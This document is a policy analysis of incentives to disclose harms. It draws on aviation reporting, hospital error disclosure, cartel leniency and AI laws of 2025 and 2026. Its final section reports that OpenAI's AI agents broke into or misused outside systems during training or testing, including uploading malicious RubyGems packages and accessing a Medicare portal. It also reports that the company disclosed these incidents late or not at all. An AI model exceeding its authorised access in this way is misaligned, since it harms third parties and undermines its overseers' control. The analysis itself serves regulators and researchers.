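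The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Linda Connell, who later directed the system that replaced it, told General Aviation News (2012) that the programme received no reports. Pilots wouldn't confess to an agency that could take away their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month in the early days, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

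Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what they get in return. The FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if:

- they broke the rule by accident;
- the case doesn't involve a crime, an aircraft accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years;
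- they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

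Reporting a covered mistake therefore saves a pilot, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance that the FAA finds out some other way. Pilots gain most by reporting mistakes that somebody else may have seen, such as flying at the wrong altitude in view of a controller's radar. Mistakes that nobody else could have noticed are probably under-represented in the reports. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper in favour of confidential reporting, includes the caveat that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong.

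By 2023 NASA was receiving 8,841 reports a month, about 22 times as many as at the start. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million. The number of reports depends partly on how much people fly, and it fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Some of the growth also comes from copies of reports sent to other programmes. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that controllers' share rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after they got their own protected programme and NASA began processing copies of the reports they sent to it.

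The reports lead to fixes. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to airports, manufacturers and others who could fix a hazard. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. The existing markings met the official standard, so a penalty for breaking it would not have uncovered the problem.

### Denmark's change of law

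Danish air traffic controllers used to report very few incidents. The authorities could prosecute them over what they reported, and had to release the reports to journalists who asked. Parliament changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the new rules, drawing on an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at the air traffic control provider Naviair. Controllers and pilots must report incidents, and can be fined if they don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing the name of someone who filed a report is an offence.

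Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to figures from Nørbjerg in a guide by GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. The Danish government's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives a similar figure. It counts 3,617 reports from all of Danish aviation in 2002, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, came from air traffic control.

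The 65-fold increase overstates the effect. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, the most serious kind in the guide's figures, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other new reports concerned equipment failures, departures from procedure and similar problems, which the regulator now listed as reportable. Reports from pilots, who already had a voluntary reporting scheme, rose by a little over 75%. The threefold rise in reports of serious incidents is still large and suggests that controllers had not reported most of them before.

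Denmark introduced immunity, confidentiality and a fine for not reporting together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The combination is close to what Kaplow and Shavell's model recommends, with a lower penalty for people who report than for people who hide. The rules also give people a reason to report before somebody else does. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only by reporting it too.

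### Whether controllers became less careful

The main objection to protecting people who report mistakes is that they will take less care to avoid them. In Murphy and Stranlund's experiment, students had more accidents when the fine for a reported accident fell far enough. Neither account of the Danish reform shows whether this happened there, because both count reports rather than errors.

American air traffic control offers a rough test. Reported controller errors rose sharply between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, as a programme protecting controllers who report errors was spreading, and the FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting. But errors also rose 39%, from 353 to 489, at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where an automatic system had for years detected aircraft that came too close together, whether or not a controller reported it.

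So part of the increase was real. That fits the objection, but the increase was measured over a single year with no comparison group, and the programme may not have contributed to it. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the scheme might come to look like an "amnesty program", according to AVweb's *ATC Safety Program Not Working*.

Pilots have a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on fines, because they are on the aircraft. An AI company's managers face no comparable danger from their chatbot's advice about medicines. Pilots also have to be careful because the NASA waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations or accidents. In the dosage case, a similar waiver would cover a fault the company found in testing, and perhaps wrong answers that nobody followed, but the company would still owe the penalty for answers that had poisoned someone.

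### Hospitals that admit their errors

American hospitals have traditionally told doctors to say nothing after a mistake and let the lawyers handle it. In July 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating each injury and telling the patient what it found. It admitted fault and offered compensation when it was responsible; otherwise it explained why it wasn't and, if necessary, defended itself in court.

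Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined 1,131 claims made against a hospital between 1995 and 2007. Under the programme, the hospital still paid for its errors, so the penalty remained. The programme tested the belief that admitting a harm costs more than staying quiet.

| Measure | Before | After |
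|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

Claims fell even though the count included those that began with the hospital's own admission. Nearly all of the clear improvement came from a drop in lawsuits. The decline in claims that never reached court could be due to chance.

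As Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge, comparing one health system before and after a change can't show that the change was responsible. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. If they fell by about a third everywhere, the programme contributed little or nothing to the health system's 36% drop. The authors also note that the health system employed its own doctors and owned its insurer, which made it easier to accept blame. Their firmest conclusion is that a hospital could start admitting errors without its liability costs going up.

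Several Massachusetts hospitals then tried a similar programme. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution*, found that 91% of the events didn't qualify for compensation and only 5% led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit. The median payment was $75,000. These figures don't show what would have happened without the programme.

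Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) added comparison hospitals in a second study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*. They reported that trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some hospitals with the programme, and that no hospital's liability trends got worse.

LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims*, dispute both findings. They argue that the study should have tested the difference between the two groups of hospitals instead of testing each group separately. At the medical centre they focused on, none of the six differences in trend was statistically significant. Some of the centre's costs had already been falling faster than the other hospitals' before the programme began, which makes those hospitals a poor comparison.

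The study had also focused mainly on trends, and so overlooked an initial jump in costs. LeCraw and colleagues calculated that compensation costs at this centre tripled relative to the comparison hospitals as soon as the programme began, and remained at least twice as high as they would otherwise have been. The jump is plausible, because a hospital that tells patients about errors they had not suspected will have some new claims to pay.

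The critics worked from published tables, not the underlying data. In *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023), Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues called the alternative method inappropriate and its results inaccurate. They also said they had not intended a causal analysis, which LeCraw and colleagues welcomed in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*. Outsiders can't settle the argument because the data are confidential, so the Massachusetts study is weak evidence that admitting errors costs hospitals nothing.

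None of these results shows whether patients were safer. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports that experts warn the link between such programmes and safety is still unproven. Lawsuits could fall because fewer patients were injured, or equally because injured patients were less angry.

The hospital results would not apply well to a developer facing a per-output penalty. Most of the events in Massachusetts led to no payment, because hospitals paid only when they were at fault. Under a strict charge for every harmful answer, a developer that admitted to 5,000 harmful answers would owe for each one, even if it was not at fault.

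### Cartels and the first firm to confess

Competition authorities impose some of the heaviest fines that companies face, but they also protect firms that confess. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Under the policy that the US Justice Department adopted in 1993, the first member to confess before an investigation starts escapes criminal fines, and its cooperating executives escape prosecution. The other members get no such promise. When the vitamin cartel collapsed in 1999, Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay a $500 million fine, while Rhône-Poulenc, which had cooperated under the leniency policy, paid none. A firm that confesses must still compensate its customers.

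Suppose each member of a two-firm cartel would owe a $100 million fine and $20 million in compensation if caught, and the authorities have a 10% chance of catching them without a confession. A firm that confesses first avoids the fine but still owes the compensation. Leaving aside the cartel's profits, silence costs each firm an expected $12 million and confessing costs $20 million, so both keep quiet. If one firm sees a 30% chance that the other will confess first, it now faces a 37% chance of being caught. Its expected cost of silence rises to about $44 million, so it confesses.

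A heavier fine makes confession more attractive because the cartel member that confesses first pays no fine. With a fine of $200 million, staying silent costs the firm $22 million even if it trusts its partner completely. In the earlier example, by contrast, a higher charge led the AI developer to conceal harms because it also owed the charge on harms it reported.

The economist Nathan Miller tested the 1993 policy in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using about twenty years of the Justice Department's cartel cases. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so Miller worked out how leniency should change the number discovered over time. If leniency helps the authorities catch existing cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also discourages firms from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels left to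 find.

Cartel discoveries followed that pattern. Miller estimated that leniency raised the rate at which the authorities detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which firms formed them by 59%. This is the best evidence in any of these fields that protecting those who report can make people more careful, or at least more law-abiding. The estimates depend on Miller's model of how cartels behave. The later fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels hid better, or that prosecutors had moved on to bigger cases that took longer.

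Leniency probably didn't weaken deterrence, because no firm could count on it. Only the first cartel member to confess gets leniency, so a firm that joins a cartel must expect to pay the full fine if another member confesses first. A pilot, by contrast, knows in advance that an honest mistake will qualify for protection.

An AI developer that finds a fault alone has no partner that might report it first. The closest parallel to a cartel is a fault in a general-purpose model that another company has built into its own product. If a regulator waived the penalty only for the first company to report, each would have to worry that the other would report first. The two might also agree to keep quiet, as cartel members do, and a continuing contract between them would make that agreement easier to enforce.

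### Protecting the employee or the company

The NASA waiver and the Danish immunity mainly protect people, while cartel leniency and the immunity that some states offer polluters mainly protect firms. Michigan's hospitals still paid malpractice settlements but shielded their staff. They usually settled in the hospital's name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments.

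Protecting only the employee leaves the company with a reason to prevent harm and can make silence riskier for it. In the earlier example, five employees who each had a 5% chance of revealing a harm raised the overall detection probability to 38%. With a $1 million penalty for silence, the developer would report any harm with a charge of up to about $615,000. If legal protection raised each employee's chance of speaking to 20%, the detection probability would be about 74%, and the developer would report harms with charges of up to about $2.8 million.

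This works only if the employee's report can reach someone with the power to penalise the company. A report to a body like NASA, which removes names before passing reports on, would help other developers avoid the same fault but would not put more pressure on the company that had it. A company's own confidential channel would help even less. NASA warns that organisations running their own schemes may suppress findings that make them look bad, and that the rest of the industry learns nothing unless these organisations share the reports.

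### What the public learns

Aviation programmes obtained reports partly by promising that the public would not learn who had made them. NASA publishes a searchable selection of reports with identifying details removed. Denmark exempted its reports from the freedom of information law and gives the public summaries and statistics instead, so Danish investigators know far more about a particular incident than a passenger can find out. Michigan's hospitals told the injured patient, which is different from telling other patients or the regulator.

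Reports are also easier to anonymise in aviation than they would be in AI. A report of a missed altitude could come from any of thousands of flights. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an account of how a model failed might identify its developer to anyone in the industry. An AI regulator might therefore have to either leave out so much detail that nobody could learn from the report or let readers work out whose model it was. A company identified this way could face lawsuits and lose customers even if the regulator waived its fines.

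## What AI laws of 2025 and 2026 charge for

Most AI laws passed in 2025 and 2026 don't penalize developers for each harmful output. State chatbot laws mainly penalize companies for lacking safeguards, and laws on the most advanced models penalize them for failing to file reports or filing false ones. Only the laws on AI-made sexual images come close to a per-output penalty, because their penalties depend on the number of images or uses.

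In the table's last column, "no protection" means that the penalty provisions don't stop anyone from using a company's own report against it.

| Law | Conduct penalised | Sum | Unit of counting | Cap on the total | Who may sue | Use of reports against the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Missing safeguards and notices | $1,000, or actual damages if greater | Violation | None | Injured people | No protection |
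| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Breach of the act's duties | $1,000, or actual damages if greater | Violation | $500,000 per operator, unless actual damages are greater | Attorney general | No protection |
| California AB 621 (sexual deepfakes) | Making and disclosing images without consent, or helping to | Victims: $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 for malice. Prosecutors: $25,000, or $50,000 for malice | Victims: work. Prosecutors: violation | None | The person shown; public prosecutors | No protection |
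| Minnesota nudification law | Offering tools that undress people in images | Up to $500,000 | Access, download or use | None | The person shown; attorney general | No protection |
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | Missing reports, false statements, breach of own framework | Up to $1 million | Violation | None | Attorney general | No protection |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Violation | None | Attorney general | No protection |
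| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in SB 53, plus missing audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Violation | None | Attorney general | No protection, but exempt from public-records requests |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Breach of developers' duties, including incident reporting | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Company's turnover | The same ceiling | European Commission | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing |

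The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Idaho's on July 1, 2027. For now, their text is better evidence of what legislators want to discourage than of how companies respond.

### What counts as one violation

SB 243's charge of $1,000 per violation can produce very different totals, depending on how a court counts violations. The operator of a companion chatbot (one designed for continuing social conversation) must remind users it knows to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. Suppose the reminder fails for a month, and 200 children each miss 30 reminders and suffer an injury as a result. The operator owes at least $200,000 if a court counts one violation per child, and at least $6 million if it counts every missed reminder. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the remedy doesn't specify which count applies.

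The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) also charges $1,000 per violation but caps the total at $500,000 per operator. A company with 6,000 violations would owe $500,000 instead of $6 million. Once a company reaches the cap, it has less reason to fix the problem quickly because further violations add nothing to the penalty. A company can owe more than the cap if actual damages are greater, so the cap mostly limits penalties for violations that do little measurable harm. The penalty clause sets no period for the cap. If the cap covers an operator's whole existence instead of one year or one lawsuit, a company that has paid in full once could break the rules again at little cost.

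A cap does lower the penalty for silence needed to make companies report their errors. In the earlier dosage example, that penalty had to reach $20 million before the company would report 5,000 wrong answers. If the total charge were capped at $500,000, a $2 million penalty would be enough, however many wrong answers there were.

Idaho also exempts a model's developer when another company offers the chatbot to the public, which gives the developer less reason to look for faults.

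As amended in June 2026, California's SB 1119, the bill on children's chatbots, would let public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 per child for each intentional one. For a violation that affected 1,000 children, the maximum would be $5 million if it was negligent and $15 million if it was intentional. The bill would also make operators document the risks their chatbots pose to children. If an operator documented a risk and did nothing about it, prosecutors could cite the document to show that the violation was intentional. Annual audit reports would be confidential, but the attorney general could share them with other prosecutors for enforcement. Because the assessment and the audit would be compulsory, a company couldn't protect itself by refusing to look for risks, but it would have a reason to keep the assessment vague.

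Another part of the bill would make violations harder to count. Operators would have to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot keep a longer memory. This would protect children's privacy but destroy the best evidence of what the chatbot told them.

Who can bring a case also matters. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) found that most chatbot bills would rely on attorneys general for enforcement, while a significant minority would let private citizens sue. Private lawsuits raise the chance that a company pays for harms that users can recognise. Attorneys general have limited staff, but they can be more lenient with a company that came forward voluntarily, whereas an injured user has no reason to be.

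### Counting images and uses

The California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), or AB 621, uses two units of counting, one of which is the work. A person who appears in an AI-made sexual image without consent can claim between $1,500 and $50,000 for each work instead of proving a loss. That award covers everything the defendant did with the work. If a website shows one image 1,000 times, the victim can claim at most $50,000 this way, or $250,000 if the website acted with malice. If it makes 1,000 different images, the range without malice is $1.5 million to $50 million.

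Prosecutors can claim $25,000 per violation without proving harm. If a court counted each of the 1,000 showings of one image as a violation, the website would owe $25 million. The victim's claim therefore gives the website a reason not to make another image, and the prosecutor's claim may also give it a reason to stop showing the first.

The law presumes that a service whose main purpose is making such images knew the person shown hadn't consented, unless it can produce written consent. This presumption doesn't apply to a general chatbot, so a claimant would have to show that the developer knew or should have known there was no consent. A company that provides hosting, payments or other services to one of these websites gets 30 days to stop after a victim or prosecutor sends it evidence. The sender has to use the company's designated complaint process only if the company displays that process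 prominently on its website, so a company gains little by hiding its complaint form, as Facebook hid its form for complaints under German law.

Minnesota law sets a penalty of up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use" of a tool that makes a clothed person in a picture appear nude. People shown in the images can also sue for up to three times their losses, according to the Minnesota House Research Department (2026).

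An earlier draft made $500,000 the minimum penalty for each use, according to the Minnesota House Research Department, so a company would have owed at least $2.5 billion for 5,000 uses. That total is now the maximum for that many uses. A court can choose a much smaller sum for each use, so the total no longer has to rise in proportion to the number of uses.

Few companies that run nudification tools could pay anything close to the maximum penalty under Minnesota's law. A company's usage logs would be the obvious way to count violations, which gives it a reason not to keep any. The safest response is to block the tool in Minnesota. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, the law may face a free-speech challenge because it restricts access to software rather than directly restricting unlawful conduct.

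### Penalties for silence

For the most advanced models, American states have moved from penalising harm to penalising failure to disclose. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have penalised developers whose violations caused serious harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then proposed stronger transparency requirements and whistleblower protections in SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the final law dropped liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

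New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. The trade association CCIA objected to the bill's penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

Both laws now penalise the same conduct. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), a large developer can owe a penalty if it:

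- fails to publish or file a required document;
- makes a false or misleading statement about the risks or its handling of them;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own framework, the published document in which it explains how it manages catastrophic risks.

Neither section charges anything for the harm itself, and New York's expressly gives injured people no right to sue under the act.

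Illinois, the third state to pass such a law, copied most of this. Its engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. California allows 15 days, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Both states allow only 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

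The wrong medicine doses would probably never count as a critical safety incident. The Illinois bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Bad medical advice doesn't meet this second condition, even if it kills 60 people. The other reportable incidents are thefts of a model or losses of control that injure someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

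For incidents that do qualify, the penalty is small compared with the lawsuits that might follow. If the developer has a one-in-five chance of being found out, the earlier calculation implies that a $1 million penalty deters silence only when reporting would cost less than $250,000. A $3 million penalty raises that limit to $750,000. Claims over 50 deaths would far exceed either limit. A disaster of that size is hard to hide, but a developer might be able to hide its model's part in it.

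A developer that has missed the deadline also has little reason to report late, because it has already committed the violation. The attorney general could seek a smaller penalty for a late report, since the amount depends on severity, but the developer can't count on that. A penalty for each day without a report would give it a reason to file. Illinois has a daily penalty of $1,000, but it applies only to a separate statement of the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

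The Illinois bill exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists. The attorney general still receives every report and is the only person who can sue under the act. The bill preserves remedies under other laws, so injured people could still bring an ordinary lawsuit.

### Do developers promise less?

Punishing developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to test whether every new version of a model can help with biological weapons will break that promise if it skips one test, but it could hardly break a promise to assess serious risks "where appropriate".

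The laws allow a good deal of vagueness. Illinois lists ten subjects a framework must cover, such as protecting unreleased models from theft, but lets the company decide how to deal with each. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that SB 53 and the EU's rules leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

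The fines alone probably have little effect on what developers promise. Suppose a specific promise gives a developer a 10% chance of a violation each year. Even if the attorney general always found out and won the maximum for a first violation, the promise would cost an average of $100,000 a year. That is 0.02% of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois law covers. Lawyers may worry more that customers or shareholders will cite the broken promise in a separate lawsuit.

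Developers also have reasons to be specific. Business customers may want to know what a developer tests for, and Illinois requires a company that weakens its framework to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Researchers could test which pressure is stronger by comparing the frameworks that companies published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with later versions, and counting the promises in each that are precise enough for an outsider to check.

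The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read documents on site without taking notes. The audit report lists any material departures from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

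The audits should make false claims of compliance riskier, but they may also make vague promises more attractive. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says they check companies against "their own standards", so a developer that makes fewer precise commitments will have fewer departures to explain. Developers also choose their auditors and decide whether to rehire them, though they can't make payment depend on the result.

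The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. They may expect to pass the audits easily, or they may already do most of what the law requires.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a report on all three state laws, defends their general approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a fair answer to critics who want legislators to write the safety standards, since a test that is useful this year may be pointless next year. But a state could let developers choose their tests and still require them to name the test, the result that would stop a release, and the person who decides.

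### Europe's duty to report

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If one of the 5,000 wrong doses put a patient in intensive care, the developer would apparently have to report it in the EU, but would not in Illinois.

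The definition fits cyberattacks badly. The Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use, before they added the rules on general-purpose models. For instance, "property" seems to mean physical objects, so an attack that only damaged data might not count. The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches", but they don't bind the courts. The reporting duty may also not cover models that a company uses only internally, and some of the incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

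The penalty is much larger than in the American states. A developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €300 million for hiding an incident instead of reporting it, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. The fine doesn't depend on the number of harmful outputs, and the Commission can also impose it for breaking other duties in the Act.

Under Europe's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A report therefore doesn't by itself lead to a fine or liability. But the Commission can still investigate the facts in it, and the assurance is much weaker than the waiver American pilots get when they report to NASA.

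### Wider definitions and near misses

California is considering whether to require more reports. The governor has ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI, which has published a list of proposals, objects that three of SB 53's four categories of incident require physical harm to have already happened. A developer might therefore not have to report that a foreign government stole its model, or that its model broke out of a test and attacked another company. The fourth category covers deception by a model, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the developer can't judge with confidence.

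The institute would make developers report thefts of unreleased models, escapes from control and autonomous cyberattacks, even if no one was hurt. Developers can observe these events, so lawyers would have less to argue about. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they judged important for public safety.

Reporting requirements could usefully be extended to near misses, because these have not yet caused harm and so there is usually little to penalize. Reporting them can still hurt a company's reputation, and a developer that reports hundreds of trivial ones could bury the serious ones, as banks facing heavy fines may have done with suspicious transactions. The clause on what the developer thinks important can instead lead to too little reporting, because a developer does not have to report an event under it if it never forms an opinion about that event.

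Two of the other proposals address developers that avoid looking for problems. Under SB 53, large developers send the state summaries of whatever risk assessments they choose to make of the internal use of their models. The institute points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. It proposes requiring quarterly reports on specified risks and reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Both would be useful, but a regulator would still find it hard to judge whether a search was serious or a formality.

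The state would also gain powers to investigate, and developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. At present, developers only have to report the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticizes state laws generally for requiring reports without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. Without such evidence, a regulator can't easily tell an honest report from one that understates an incident.

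Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier models would burden relatively harmless ones, but accepts that a definition can also be too narrow. The institute expects more efficient training to soon produce dangerous models below the 10²⁶ threshold, so it would apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. This would place no new duties on small companies, but CCIA argued in California that small developers can also build influential and risky models, which the change would not cover.

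### Safe harbours and immunity

The most modest safe-harbour proposal is for Europe. The institute suggests that the AI Office could shield developers from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do for pilots. If that goes too far, the office could issue guidance, without new legislation, saying that it will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and will favour monitoring them over punishing them.

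A regulator can issue guidance quickly, but developers would find it hard to rely on. As with the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy on self-reported pollution, a developer couldn't hold the regulator to it, and people who had been harmed could still sue. The office would also have to know that a developer had reported all its incidents, which it can't see. Still, the risk to safety is small if the leniency covers honest reporting but not a failure to correct the fault.

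*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger exchange. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. A developer could then look for ways its model might be misused without creating evidence for a later lawsuit over that misuse.

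The immunity would do the least damage where harms seldom lead to lawsuits anyway, such as attacks with AI-written malware. There, a certifier that inspected the developer's safeguards beforehand might do more for safety than a small chance of a lawsuit. But the immunity would also cover misuse that victims could trace and prove. Developers' care would then depend on the certifiers. If developers could choose among them, certifiers might compete by being lenient, as cyber insurers did when they stopped insisting on written reports. Government supervision would have to prevent that.

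The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their systems. To qualify, developers would have had to publish technical documents on how the systems worked and where they failed. If a doctor relied on a wrong dose from a chatbot, the patient could sue the doctor but generally not the developer.

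Supporters can argue that a doctor who has read about a weakness can better guard against it, and that developers will describe weaknesses more openly if the description can't be used to sue them. But publishing a weakness costs much less than fixing it. A developer that has listed wrong doses among its chatbot's known failures would have less reason to spend money correcting them, and a busy doctor may never read the list. The bill also rewarded developers for publishing general safety documents, which they already publish for their own reasons, instead of the incident reports that a per-output penalty gives them most reason to withhold.

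## What AI developers have disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's record in 2026 is an early example of how a large developer behaves when the law requires it to report serious incidents. At least four times between May and July, OpenAI was training or testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) when they broke into or misused other organisations' systems. The company announced one incident itself and told the victim of another after almost three months. It confirmed the other two only after outside researchers traced them to its agents.

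### Four incidents at OpenAI

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki | May | Outside researchers, September 4 | Apparently none |
| RubyGems, a library of software packages | May 11 | Outside researchers, September 11 | None by September 18 |
| Australian government health portal | June 18 | Australian government, September | Not publicly known |
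| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July | OpenAI, July | Yes |

The RubyGems case shows that people can notice a harm without knowing who caused it. OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages, and the RubyGems security team paused new accounts within a day. Researchers later connected the packages to OpenAI through names in the files and similarities to the wiki incident (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). If victims notice nine attacks in ten but can name the developer in only one of those nine, the detection probability is 10%, not 90%.

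OpenAI confirmed the incident after the researchers published their findings. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026), the company described the agents' tasks as benign and said the agents had retrieved public information.

The researchers reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison sees two possible reasons, both bad: OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own logs, or found it and decided to say nothing. The first is plausible because OpenAI went back through billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach, and a search that large could easily miss things. Missing the attack would be a failure of self-audit rather than disclosure, though either way RubyGems was not told.

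The Australian case is clearer, because OpenAI knew about the breach and waited to report it. An agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, says that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email came 84 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known for about 29 of them. The company told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

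According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The explanation is believable, since companies often want to know what happened before they admit it, but earlier disclosure would have let the agency start fixing the weakness four weeks sooner.

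The simple models of reporting would have predicted OpenAI to say nothing. The agency doesn't seem to have noticed the breach before OpenAI's email, so the chance of detection looked low. By September, though, researchers had begun tracing OpenAI's agents across the internet, and the company may have expected them to find this incident too. It may also have thought it owed the agency a warning.

### The penalties at stake

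None of the reporting laws that applied to these incidents based penalties on the number of intrusions. The EU's AI Act required developers to report serious incidents, but the European Commission could not fine them for breaking this rule until August 2, 2026, after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach.

California state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California therefore had no penalty for staying silent about the most serious of the four cases. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and its government said it would examine whether the breach had broken existing law.

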